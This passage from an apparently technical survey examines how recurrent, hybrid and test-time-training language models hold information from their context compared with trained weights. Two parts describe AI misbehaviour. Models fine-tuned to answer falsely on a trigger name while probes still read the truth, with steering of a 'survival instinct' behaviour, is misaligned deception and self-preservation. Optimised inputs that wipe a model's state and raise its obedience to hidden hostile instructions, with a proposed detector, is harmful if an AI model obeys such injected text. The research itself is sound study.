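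Keys from real text are not exactly perpendicular. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $n$ other items with unrelated values produce interference about $\sqrt{n/d}$ times the size of the value. With 128 dimensions, 32 other items produce interference half as large as the value. The model can still answer correctly, because later layers may only have to identify which of a few candidate names the noisy vector most resembles.

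Real models have many such matrices. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, each of the model's Mamba-2 layers has 64 heads, a head dimension of 64 and a state dimension of 128. That makes 524,288 numbers per layer, or about 12 million across the 23 Mamba-2 layers. The key-value cache of Llama 3 70B, a larger model, holds that many numbers after 74 tokens.

### Copying a text and looking things up in it

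Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit for any model with a fixed-size state, whatever its update rule. Suppose the model reads a random string of $L$ tokens, each one of $D$ possible tokens, and then has to repeat it. The state at the end of the string determines everything the model goes on to write. If the state can take $|\mathcal{S}|$ different settings, the model can produce at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ different copies, but there are $D^L$ possible strings, so

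$$\text{error rate} \ge 1 - \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{D^L}$$

The memory a model needs for copying therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text. A transformer's cache already grows at that rate. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies very long strings by finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and writing the token that followed it.

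In practice, the number of bits in the state seldom limits what a recurrent model can recall. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 32-bit numbers could encode at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and that 12 million 16-bit numbers could encode more than 10 million. The recurrent models of 2024 failed at far shorter lengths. When they trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, the recurrent models dropped to zero accuracy almost as soon as the strings got longer, while the best transformer was nearly perfect at 1,000 letters.

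They also compared pretrained Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data. Each model read a made-up phone book and was asked for one person's number. With about 70 entries or more, the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting ordinary text. Mamba also had more trouble copying passages after the researchers shuffled the words. Even the largest Mamba never correctly copied a shuffled passage of 300 tokens, which suggests that Mamba uses the regularities of normal prose to compress text into its state.

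Whether the question came before or after the text made a large difference. In one task, small models had to find a given sequence in a text and write what came after it. When the sequence came at the end, recurrent models did badly on texts longer than those they had trained on. When it came first, they handled longer texts perfectly, because they could look for the sequence as they read and ignore everything else. A recurrent model has to select what to keep as it reads, whereas a model with a cache can wait until the question arrives. A recurrent model should therefore find it easier to learn who leads Norvik if the user asks before pasting the press release.

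### Hybrid models

Jelassi and colleagues recommended combining state-space layers with some form of attention, and developers have since done so on a large scale. In these hybrid models, most of the layers that pass information between tokens are recurrent, and a few keep an ordinary cache. The copying limit no longer applies, because part of the memory grows with the text.

NVIDIA's Nemotron models are one example. In Nemotron-H, from 2025, about 8 per cent of all layers are attention, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). Nemotron 3 Nano has 52 layers: 23 Mamba-2, 6 attention and 23 mixture-of-experts, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward layer with many alternative ones and uses only a few for each token. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives speed as the reason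 for using so few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead combines attention with a gated delta rule. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 48-billion-parameter model with Kimi Delta Attention and compared it with a full-attention model trained in the same way. The hybrid did better on every task they evaluated, used up to 75 per cent less cache and ran up to six times as fast on texts of a million tokens. The 75 per cent saving matches the model's ratio of three recurrent layers to each attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, from 2026, uses the same ratio with Gated DeltaNet.

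In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026), which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is also built on Kimi Delta Attention. Its announcement ranks it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists full attention in every fourth layer up to layer 92 and again in layer 93, which makes 24 of the 93 layers. Each head in the other 69 layers keeps one 128-by-128 matrix (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). hfviewer, a website that catalogues model architectures, found linear-attention layers in 29 per cent of the new models it listed that quarter, up from almost none a year earlier.

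When K3 processes the press release about Paul Mensah, 24 layers store separate keys and values for each token, and 69 layers fold the same tokens into matrices that already contain the earlier conversation. Information "in the context" is therefore stored in two ways within one model, and the answer "Mensah" could depend on either or both.

### Reading and steering a recurrent model

Researchers have many methods for identifying and changing what a transformer represents. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried several of them on Mamba and RWKV-5, an earlier relative of RWKV-7.

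One of their experiments is directly relevant to belief. They fine-tuned copies of Mamba 2.8B and of a transformer of similar size, BTLM-3B, on eleven tasks, so that the models answered truthfully when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and made systematic errors when "Bob" was. They then trained probes, which are linear formulas that predict true or false from a token's running vector. They trained the probes only on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob.

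Paulo and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing. A standard probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. Across all tasks and types of probe, the averages were 0.71 and 0.67. Scores varied widely between tasks. In Mamba, the probes averaged 0.92 on judging the sentiment of a text but 0.50 on modular addition and on squaring numbers. On at least some subjects, Mamba carried information about the right answer while giving a wrong one. But the probes read the running vectors, which every architecture of this kind has, and not the recurrent state.

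In another experiment, Paulo and colleagues did intervene on the state, by adding the average difference between the states that two opposite prompts produce. For RWKV-5 with 7 billion parameters, the prompts were "Use French" and "Write in English". They added half the difference just before the model answered a request for a story about dogs, and it told the story in French. Ordinary steering adds a vector to the running vector of each new token, but here one change to the state was enough, because the model reads from the state at every later token. In multiple-choice tests of behaviours such as a survival instinct, steering both the state and the running vectors worked only slightly better than steering the running vectors alone. Steering the running vectors changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM.

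Changing a single fact is harder than changing the language of a story. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, did it by changing the slow weights. To locate a fact, they ran Mamba 2.8B on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and on the same sentence about Pelé, then copied internal vectors from the first run into the second and measured how far the answer moved from soccer back to basketball. Over 400 facts, the copied vectors had the most effect at the end of the person's name in the early and middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in the late layers. Transformers show the same pattern. The output of the recurrent part had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt, as attention does in a transformer.

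Sen Sharma and colleagues then edited facts with ROME, a method that adds a single outer product to one trained matrix. For the prompt "Emmanuel Macron is the President of", ROME finds the vector that enters the matrix at the end of Macron's name and the output vector that would make the model continue with "England". It then changes the matrix so that the first vector produces the second. The change is meant to leave the model's answers about other presidents the same. On 2,000 such edits, ROME worked well over a range of early and middle layers, and best in the matrix that produces each block's output. The edit is very close in form to a delta-rule write, with the trained matrix as the memory, but it applies to every later conversation.

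In hybrid models, it is also unclear which part of the model performs a task. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and two hybrids, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They gave each model ten solved examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and recorded the average output of each head at the end of the prompt. They then identified which heads carry the task by adding these averages, called function vectors, back to the heads they came from while the model answered a question without examples.

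In both hybrids the attention heads mattered most, and steering the recurrent heads helped only marginally or did harm. Mamba-2 on its own hardly responded to steering. Wang and colleagues also divided their tasks into 17 that draw on stored knowledge, like naming capitals, and 16 that require understanding a given passage, like judging its sentiment. In most of the models, different heads were important for the two groups, and the vectors had weaker, more scattered effects on the passage tasks. This doesn't establish a line between parametric and in-context belief inside the network, because naming a capital and judging the tone of a passage are different activities, and the heads may differ because of the task rather than the source of the information. A sharper test would keep the question and answer the same, with the information coming once from training and once from the text.

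### Losing track of the source

Each entry in a key-value cache belongs to one position in the text, so an engineer can block a later token from using the press release and see how the answer changes. Sen Sharma and colleagues found it hard to block the link between two specific tokens in Mamba. Before the recurrent step, Mamba mixes each token with its neighbours and applies a non-linear function, which makes their contributions hard to separate. They could block a token from influencing all later tokens at once, but this also changed every token between the two they were studying.

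Anyone who still has the text can trace some of the sources of an output by running the model on it again and recording the keys, values and gates. For a Mamba-2 layer, the formula $m_{ti}\,(k_i \cdot q_t)$ gives each token's exact share in the layer's output. A similar calculation works for Gated DeltaNet because each update is linear in the old state, which makes it possible to work out how much of each earlier write is left. These shares apply only within a single layer.

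The difference also affects how companies serve these models. A server can cut a cache off at any token and reuse the first part for another conversation that begins the same way. An earlier recurrent state can't be recovered from the final one, so the server must have saved a copy at the point where it wants to resume. According to Kimi's announcement of K3, Kimi Delta Attention creates new challenges for this kind of reuse, and the company wrote new serving software to handle it.

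A recurrent state holds content from the current conversation but, like slow weights and unlike a cache, keeps no separate record of where that content came from. It may hold Mensah's name with no sign of whether the name came from the company's press release, a forged one, or the user's guess, unless the slow weights happened to store the source too.

### Inputs that wipe the state

If a single token can make a model forget, the model can also lose information it still needs. Le Mercier and colleagues found that certain short inputs make Mamba lose most of what its state held, and they proved that the gating rule allows this in both Mamba and Mamba-2. They tested the effect with prompts that began with summaries of scientific papers, followed by one of these inputs, then unrelated summaries, and finally true-or-false questions about the first set. A score of 0 meant guessing and 1 meant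 a perfect result.

Mamba 2.8B scored 0.24 without such an input and 0.09 on average with one. A score of 0.24 corresponds to only 62 per cent correct answers, so the drop is less informative than it would be for a stronger model. Pythia, the transformer of the same size, scored close to chance throughout, so it is a poor comparison. SmolLM3, a more capable transformer with 3 billion parameters, stayed between 0.98 and 1 in every condition. Telling Mamba in advance to disregard such inputs did not prevent the drop.

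Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid of 52 billion parameters with seven Mamba layers for each attention layer, scored above 0.99 when the disruptive input was in ordinary language. Its score collapsed under inputs that the researchers had optimised with access to a model's internals. Jamba's attention layers still had the summaries in their caches, so a hybrid cannot always use what is in its cache. Jamba probably failed because the queries for that cache come from vectors that have passed through the damaged layers. The optimised inputs also made Jamba more likely to obey hostile instructions hidden in a text.

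Le Mercier and colleagues found that activation size in a narrow band of Mamba's layers tracked the failures almost perfectly, so it could serve as a warning signal. *CLASP* (2026) proposes a defence for hybrid models and suggests that a detector for these inputs might also catch some ordinary prompt injections.

Wiping a recurrent model's state removes a belief without replacing it. If the model lost the press release this way, its slow weights would still encode Ruth Adler as Norvik's chief executive, and it would probably name her. A user who saw only the answer could not tell whether the model had rejected the press release, never received it, or read it and lost it.

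## Memories that are small networks trained on keys and values

The delta rule trains one matrix while a model reads. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced that matrix with a small neural network of any design and updated it by ordinary gradient descent. They reasoned that because training compresses an enormous amount of text into a language model's weights, it might also compress a long context well. They call the result a test-time training layer, or TTT layer, because it keeps training while people use the model.

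### How a TTT layer works

The layer's recurrent state is $W$, the parameters of the small network $f$. For each token, slow matrices compute a key, a value and a query, as in attention. The layer runs $f$ on the key, measures how far the output is from the value, and changes $W$ by one gradient step that reduces the error. It then runs the updated network on the query:

$$
W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_W \lVert f(k_t; W_{t-1}) - v_t \rVert^2, \qquad o_t = f(q_t; W_t)
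$$

Suppose a token in the press release produces a key that represents Norvik's chief executive and a value that represents Paul Mensah. The step changes $W$ so that the output of $f$ for this key is closer to this value. If a later question produces a similar query, the output should resemble the value for Mensah, even though the program has discarded the key and value.

Sun and colleagues tried two versions of $f$. TTT-Linear multiplies its input by one matrix, and TTT-MLP has two layers. For stability, both normalise the result and add the input back to it. Without these two steps, TTT-Linear is the delta rule with $b = 2\eta$, because this loss lacks the factor of one half. It becomes linear attention if $W$ starts at zero and the model computes every gradient at that starting point instead of at the current weights. The network then returns zero for every key, so nothing is subtracted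 from $v$, and with $\eta = 1/2$ each token adds $v k^\top$ to $W$.

The layers that Sun and colleagues trained are between these two cases. A gradient at the current weights can't be computed until the previous token's update is done, which is slow on a GPU. They therefore processed 16 tokens at a time and computed all 16 gradients at the weights from the start of the batch. In a 125-million-parameter model, replacing a single batch of 2,048 tokens with batches of 16 lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any single change they tested.

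"Learning to (Learn at Test Time)" reports results for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. On long books, the perplexity of the TTT models and the transformer kept falling up to 32,000 tokens, while Mamba's levelled off after about 16,000. TTT-MLP used long texts better than TTT-Linear but took much longer to run.

### What the outer loop learns

The error that $W$ reduces measures only how well $f$ turns keys into values, not how well the model predicts text. The slow weights produce both the keys and the values. Sun and colleagues call the updates to $W$ the inner loop and the ordinary training of the whole model the outer loop. The outer loop minimises the error in predicting the next token and backpropagates through the inner loop's gradient steps, so the slow weights learn to produce keys and values that are worth storing. It also learns the starting weights $W_0$ and a rule that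 sets the step size for each token.

After training, the slow weights stay fixed, but the inner loop keeps updating the fast weights, which return to $W_0$ before each new sequence (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Universal Test-Time Training*). $W$ is therefore always the sum of $W_0$, which every conversation shares, and the changes made by the current text. The same matrix could hold Ruth Adler's name from $W_0$ and Mensah's from the changes. In Sun and colleagues' models $W_0$ is too small to hold many facts, but later designs have made this network far larger.

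### Titans, LaCT and MesaNet

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, changed how the memory takes its steps. They call the gradient "surprise", because it is large when the memory's output for a key is far from the value. They worried that a memory would store a surprising token and miss what follows it, so they added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next ones. They also let the memory forget by weight decay. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) gives a recurrence with both:

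$$
M_t = \beta_t M_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_W \ell_t, \qquad W_t = \gamma_t W_{t-1} + M_t
$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on the current token, $\beta_t$ sets how much of the last step carries over, and $\gamma_t$ is a forgetting factor like those in Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. Momentum repeats the write of a surprising token, so at a constant $\beta$ of 0.5 that write eventually counts double. It does not directly enlarge the writes of the tokens that follow, so the algebra does not quite match the motivation. Behrouz and colleagues combined the memory with attention over a limited window and reported accurate retrieval from texts of more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, notes that the original came without code and left several design choices unclear.

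*Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) introduces large-chunk test-time training (LaCT) to make test-time training faster. It reports that earlier TTT layers often used less than 5 per cent of a graphics chip's computing power because they updated after every few tokens. LaCT updates once per chunk of 2,048 to a million tokens and uses up to 70 per cent. This made it practical to use a network of three matrices as the memory, with up to 40 per cent as many numbers as the model has parameters, compared with 0.1 to 5 per cent in earlier methods.

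LaCT uses the loss $-f(k) \cdot v$, which gives plain addition when $f$ is a single matrix. This loss has no minimum, so LaCT rescales the weights after each step to stop them from growing. The memory treats a chunk as an unordered set. When a chunk contains the statement that Adler led Norvik and then the statement that Mensah replaced her, the update rule ignores their order. LaCT captures the order with ordinary attention over a window of nearby tokens.

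All these models take a step and move on. MesaNet, also from 2025, uses a single matrix but computes the one that best fits all the pairs so far. The delta rule's single step, which *DeltaNet-PC* (2026) identifies with the classic least-mean-squares rule, looks only at the newest pair. Leaving out a small penalty that keeps the inverse well defined, the best fit to all the pairs is

$$
S_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \le t} k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}
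$$

The first factor is the matrix of linear attention, and the second corrects for overlap between keys. In the earlier example with two overlapping keys, the first factor is $(2.2, 1.6)$ and the product is $(1, 1.75)$. The delta rule would approach this product only after many passes over the pairs.

When a text revises a fact, the best fit to the whole text may not give the current value. If the same key appears first with the value 1 and later with the value 5, least squares returns the average, 3, while the delta rule with $b = 1$ returns 5. Least squares with half as much weight on the older pair returns 3.67. Without strong forgetting, a least-squares memory would return a blend of Adler and Mensah.

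### Test-time regression

Wang, Shi and Fox proposed in 2025 that all of these are ways of solving one problem, which they call test-time regression. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) summarises the problem as fitting a function $m$ to past pairs $(k_i, v_i)$ so that $m(k_i) \approx v_i$, then returning $m(q)$. Designs differ in the kind of function they fit and how they fit it.

| Memory | Function | How the model fits it |
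|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | One matrix | Least squares, ignoring overlap between keys |
| Delta rule | One matrix | One gradient step per token |
| MesaNet | One matrix | Full least squares |
| TTT-MLP | Two-layer network | Gradient steps, with gradients in batches of 16 tokens |
| Titans | Deeper network | Gradient steps with momentum and weight decay |
| LaCT | Three-matrix network | One step per large chunk, on the dot-product loss |
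| Softmax attention | Weighted average of the stored values | No fitting |

The last row comes from a standard statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which keeps all the data and averages the values, weighting each by how similar its key is to the query. Sun and colleagues proved that softmax attention is a case of it. Statisticians call such methods nonparametric, whereas parametric methods summarise the data in a fixed set of numbers. In that sense a TTT layer's knowledge of the press release is parametric and a transformer's is not, although both models got it from the context.

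### Rewriting the memory as linear attention

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) reject the regression account's suggestion that a TTT layer memorises key-value pairs and later looks them up. "KV binding" refers to an inner loop that ties keys to values, as in all the TTT layers above.

Their first theorem applies to any inner network whose last layer is a matrix $W$ with no bias. Such a network has the form $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for all the earlier layers. After one gradient step on the key $k$, with any loss $L$, the output for a query is

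$$
o = \big(W + g\,\phi(k)^\top\big)\,\phi'(q), \qquad g = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(k)}
$$

Here $\phi'$ denotes the earlier layers after the same step. This has the form of linear attention, with $\phi(k)$ as the key, $g$ as the value and $\phi'(q)$ as the query. The result requires only that the last layer be linear, because the gradient for a matrix is an outer product whatever the earlier layers do. A second theorem extends this to one step per token, so the last matrix becomes $W_0$ plus a sum of outer products.

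"Linear attention" has a broad meaning here. With LaCT's dot-product loss, $g$ is $\eta v$. With a squared error it is $2\eta(v - f(k))$, which depends on what the memory already holds, so the theorem also covers the delta rule. The layers before the last one also keep changing. Sun and colleagues' layers end in a normalisation, so they fall outside the theorem as stated, although their writes are still outer products. LaCT's language models also equalise the strength of each update across its directions. This operation is not additive, so a chunk's update does not split exactly into one term per token.

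Liu and colleagues then simplified a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters one piece at a time, retraining it after each change. The full model had a perplexity of 16.43. Updating only the last matrix gave 15.93, the best result, and plain linear attention gave 16.80. For these models, at least, most of the inner loop could be removed with little increase in perplexity.

*Modular TTT* (2026) also found that deeper memories did no better than shallow ones, and it gives an algebraic reason. Two memories can give the same output as each other for every input and still change differently when trained on the same example. For instance, a memory that multiplies its input by two numbers, $a$ and $b$, computes the same function with $a = b = 1$ as with $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$. If both versions are trained on the key 1 and the value 2, with one gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared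 error, the product $ab$ rises from 1 to 1.21 in the first and to about 1.44 in the second.

### Better fit, worse predictions

Liu and colleagues also report experiments that are hard to reconcile with a memory that stores and retrieves facts. When trained LaCT models took more inner steps on the same text, the memory fitted the keys and values better, but the models' predictions got worse. They also retrained the language model from scratch with the sign of every inner step reversed, so that each step made the fit worse. Its perplexity was 16.19, slightly better than the original's 16.43. When they used each token's key in place of its query, perplexity was 16.18. These two changes also made little difference in two vision models. In a LaCT model that renders scenes from new viewpoints, queries and keys occupied largely separate regions, so the memory received queries unlike the keys it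 had trained on.

They use the rewriting to explain these results. A model that takes extra steps runs a different attention operation from the one its slow weights learned to use. Reversing the sign changes the sign of $g$, and the slow weights learn to compensate. Using keys as queries still works because the memory's earlier layers change between the write and the read, so the same vector produces a different internal vector each time.

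The reversed-sign result is the most striking, but it is the least informative about memory. With the dot-product loss and a single matrix, gradient ascent stores $-v$ where gradient descent stores $v$, and one later matrix can reverse the sign. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, proves that this symmetry extends to deeper memories with a linear last layer, and concludes that equal performance cannot by itself show that there is no memory.

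With a squared error, the direction does matter. Suppose a memory with a step of $b = 0.5$ stores the value 1 and then the value 5 under the same key. With gradient descent, the second write reduces the old value's contribution from 0.5 to 0.25. With gradient ascent, it raises that contribution to 0.75, ignoring the overall sign. Hu trained small classifiers with this loss to learn eight classes from 12 examples. They reached 79 per cent accuracy with descent and 70 per cent with ascent.

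Using keys as queries does not rule out retrieval either. Looking up a token's own key can still return what was stored under similar keys, so the word "Norvik" in a question could retrieve what was stored under "Norvik" earlier in the text. In a memory made of one matrix, the separation between queries and keys would be weak evidence against retrieval, because doubling every key and halving every query moves the two groups apart without changing how well they match. It is stronger evidence in LaCT, whose memory is non-linear.

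In the experiment with extra steps, the inner loss fell but the model did no better. This undermines the idea that each fact in the text is an entry in a table and that the inner loss measures how accurate the entries are. An engineer therefore can't use the inner loss to measure how firmly a model has taken in Mensah's appointment. The result may be specific to models trained with fewer steps, however. *GradMem* (2026) describes a system that writes a text into a few memory vectors by gradient descent on reconstructing the text. That system retrieved key-value pairs more accurately with more steps.

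### What still passes through the fast weights

On either reading, information from the text reaches the output through $W$. Hu measured how much the predictions depend on $W$, using passages from *War and Peace*. A trained TTT-Linear model with 760 million parameters had a perplexity of 12.77, which rose to 54.18 when Hu froze the fast weights at their starting values. These models have no attention layers, so $W$ is the only route from earlier text to the next prediction, apart from short-range mixing between neighbouring tokens. Reversing the sign of the updates without retraining raised perplexity to 2,596, because the slow weights had learned to read a memory written with the original sign.

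Hu also removed the memory's own prediction from each update, leaving just the part that comes from the new value. Perplexity rose only to 13.15. Correcting old entries therefore contributes little to predicting the text of a novel, but the test included no facts that change. The step sizes in this model suggest that the memory could be slow to learn such changes. In a plain delta rule, a typical step of 0.02 closes 2 per cent of the gap between the old value and the new one, so Mensah's name would need about 34 writes to get halfway. Hu warns that normalisation makes this only a rough guide to TTT-Linear.

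Training can improve how these memories handle facts. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, Kim and Kothari (2026) gave LaCT and two delta-rule models long accounts of events in a simulated world, where an object might move from the pantry to the bedroom. They waited thousands of tokens after the last relevant event before asking where things were, then trained the slow weights on the answers. The questions covered both facts that had changed and facts that had stayed the same. On BABILong, a test that scatters the facts needed for an answer through long irrelevant text, LaCT scored 31.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent after training on the accounts alone. Kim and Kothari cannot say how much of the gain came from the delay and how much from practice at answering questions.

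Other studies from 2026 also treat fast weights as memory, with mixed results. A model in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* found a hidden passkey more than 90 per cent of the time in texts eight times as long as those it had trained on. Cai and colleagues let all layers share one memory. Their 760-million-parameter model scored only 27.9 per cent on a set of retrieval tasks, though this was the best score among the fixed-memory models they compared. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, found that LaCT forgets earlier parts of a moving scene much as a network forgets old training data. Pulling important fast weights back towards a running average of their past values improved the images. *Titan-Llama* (2026) replaces long-range attention in an existing model with a fast-weight memory, but does not settle how the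 memory retrieves what it holds.

Liu and colleagues' argument excludes models whose inner loop trains directly on predicting text. They tested only LaCT and one vision design, though they expect Titans to behave similarly.

### Gradient descent as a mark of belief

A TTT layer that can be rewritten as linear attention may still hold learned knowledge. The same algebra can write any trained matrix as its starting value plus a sum of outer products, and this includes the slow matrices that encode Adler as Norvik's chief executive. If this form ruled out learned knowledge, trained weights would hold none either.

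Using gradient descent to produce a state does not by itself make that state a learned belief. Plain linear attention is gradient descent on the dot-product loss, yet it gives exactly the same output as a cache lookup without the softmax. A least-squares memory is an even clearer example, because a program can reach the matrix $(1, 1.75)$ by taking many gradient steps or compute it directly from two sums. Either way, the model would give the same answers and respond the same way to whatever it read next, but if gradient descent were what made a state learned, only the first matrix would count.

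*ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up to *Titans*, uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" because what the model learns is normally lost when the memory is cleared. This reason concerns how long the state lasts, so it would apply equally to a memory updated without gradients. A fast weight can also stop changing within a single use. When LaCT renders new views of a scene, it first updates $W$ on the photographs and then keeps it fixed, and Zhang and colleagues describe the layer at that stage as a static weight layer.

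## Models that update their own feed-forward weights while reading

TTT layers and linear attention store what a model reads in special memories, which usually replace attention. Some other models instead update their feed-forward weights as they read. Researchers often link these weights to what a model learns in pretraining, though other matrices may store facts too. When such a model reads the press release about Paul Mensah, it may change the same matrices that encode Ruth Adler as Norvik's chief executive. Such models are therefore the hardest case for separating in-context from parametric belief by where the information is stored.

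### Dynamic evaluation

The idea is older than the transformer. Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, pointed out that a model with fixed weights keeps giving a new person's name a very low probability, however often the name recurs in a text. They argued that their network should store such information in its weights, because its recurrent state changed too quickly to hold it for long, so they kept training the network during testing. For a combination of three networks, this lowered perplexity on newspaper text from 151 to 128.

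Mikolov and colleagues noted that frequent use of "dog" in a text would also raise the probability of "cat", because the network treats related words alike. This helps the model adapt to a text's topic but is less useful for learning a single fact, since an update that favours "Mensah" may also favour similar names. The method also depends on the order of the text. On a speech recognition test whose sentences did not follow one another, updating raised the word error rate from 15.5 to 16.3 per cent.

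Researchers call this method dynamic evaluation. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, added a term that pulls the weights back towards their trained values $\theta_g$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(s) + \lambda\,(\theta_g - \theta)$$

Here $s$ is the latest segment of text and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. Older updates fade, as under a forgetting factor, so recent text has more influence. On Wikipedia articles, the full method lowered perplexity from 66.1 to 44.3. Another method, which kept a growing store of past states and the words that followed them, reached 52.0 with the same type of network.

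*Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019) reports that updating a transformer's weights as it read lowered perplexity from 18.3 to 16.4 on a larger set of Wikipedia articles. It had been unclear whether transformers would benefit, because attention might already adapt a model to the text. The improvement suggests that attention and weight updates use partly different information.

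*Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024) argues that updating during use turns parameters into "temporally changing states" and blurs the distinction between in-context learning and fine-tuning, since both condition a model on tokens it has already seen. When models read 100 books in a row, the average loss per token was 2.26 with fixed weights, 2.23 with continuous updates, and 2.20 with continuous updates and a reset to the starting weights at the beginning of each book. Without the reset, the updated model often did worse than the fixed one at the start of a new book, because it had adapted to the previous ones. A reset is less attractive when later texts build on earlier ones. *Mind the Gap* (2021) applied dynamic evaluation to dated documents from a two-year period and carried the updates forward from each document to the next.

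Rannen-Triki and colleagues expected weights to be better at storing a text's style or topic, and context to be better at storing details. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, found much the same in recent models. Saka limited Qwen3-1.7B, a small transformer, to a window of 2,000 tokens and took one gradient step for every 128 tokens of text. Each step changed only the last matrix of each feed-forward layer in the final quarter of the blocks. On 20 books, the average loss was 3.093 with the window alone, 3.091 with attention to all 32,000 tokens, and 2.922 with the window and the updates. The updates changed the matrices by only about 0.2 per cent.

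The same updates did not improve recall. On 4,000-token texts from RULER, a benchmark that mainly tests how well models find information in long artificial texts, the larger Qwen3-4B scored 84 per cent with the whole text in its context and 32 per cent with only the last 2,000 tokens. It scored 31 per cent when it updated its weights on the whole text and then answered from the last 2,000 tokens. Saka concludes that the updates adapt a model to a document's style and vocabulary.

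Storing a fact this way took far more training. One step on a sentence that stated a new fact left recall at 3 per cent. Twenty passes over the sentence raised recall to 100 per cent when the question used the original wording, but only to 50 per cent when it was reworded. After training on 30 such facts in succession, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 86.5 to 48.5 per cent, mostly because the model had stopped marking its answers in the required format. An engineer could probably store Mensah's appointment in ordinary weights by repetition, but this would probably make the model worse at unrelated tasks.

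Hybrid models with Gated DeltaNet layers gained less than 1 per cent from the updates. Saka attributes the small gain to the hybrids' recurrent state already adapting to the text in much the same way. That is plausible, but the hybrids and the transformers came from different releases and may differ in other ways.

### Training a model to be updated

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, attribute the weakness of dynamic evaluation to its starting weights, which ordinary training optimizes to predict well without further updates. Their method, TTT-E2E, instead trains the starting weights to predict well after the updates.

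They explain it with a deliberately crude model, a transformer with no attention, which can see only the current token when it predicts the next one. To give it a memory, they take a gradient step after each prediction:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$. Ordinary training minimises the average of $\ell_t(W_0)$, the loss with the starting weights. TTT-E2E minimises the average of $\ell_t(W_{t-1})$, the loss with the weights the model has when it reaches token $t$. On texts of 128 tokens, updating the weights while reading helped only slightly if the model had been trained in the ordinary way. With the new training, the crude model predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

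This training requires gradients of gradients. The outer loop has to find out how a small change in the starting weights would affect the loss after an update. The update is itself a gradient, so the outer loop must also find out how that gradient would change. For a text with two predictions and one update between them, the outer gradient is

$$\nabla \ell_1(W_0) + (I - \eta H)\,\nabla \ell_2(W_1)$$

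where $H$ contains the rates at which the gradient of $\ell_1$ changes as each weight changes.

In the earlier example, a memory multiplies its input by two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Ordinary training does not favor $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$ over $a = b = 1$, because both pairs give the same outputs. TTT-E2E would favor the unequal pair, because a memory that starts with those values learns faster from the same example.

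The full design restores attention, but only over a window of the last 8,000 tokens. The model takes one gradient step per 1,000 tokens, and the window lets it use text that it has not yet written into its weights. Each step changes only the feed-forward layers, or MLPs, in the last quarter of the blocks. In a model with 24 blocks, updating one or three was not enough to keep up with full attention as texts grew longer. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve helped little more. The whole network learns from one loss, the error in predicting the next token, whereas each of the key-value layers described earlier has its own loss.

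If such a model reads the press release at the start of a long document, Mensah's name is at first only in the attention cache. At the next gradient step, the model's errors in predicting the release change its MLPs, so both the cache and the weights then hold information from it. Once the release is more than 8,000 tokens back, it is no longer in the cache, and any information the model retains from it is in the MLPs or in the cache entries for later tokens. A belief could therefore move from the cache to the weights during a single reading without the user noticing.

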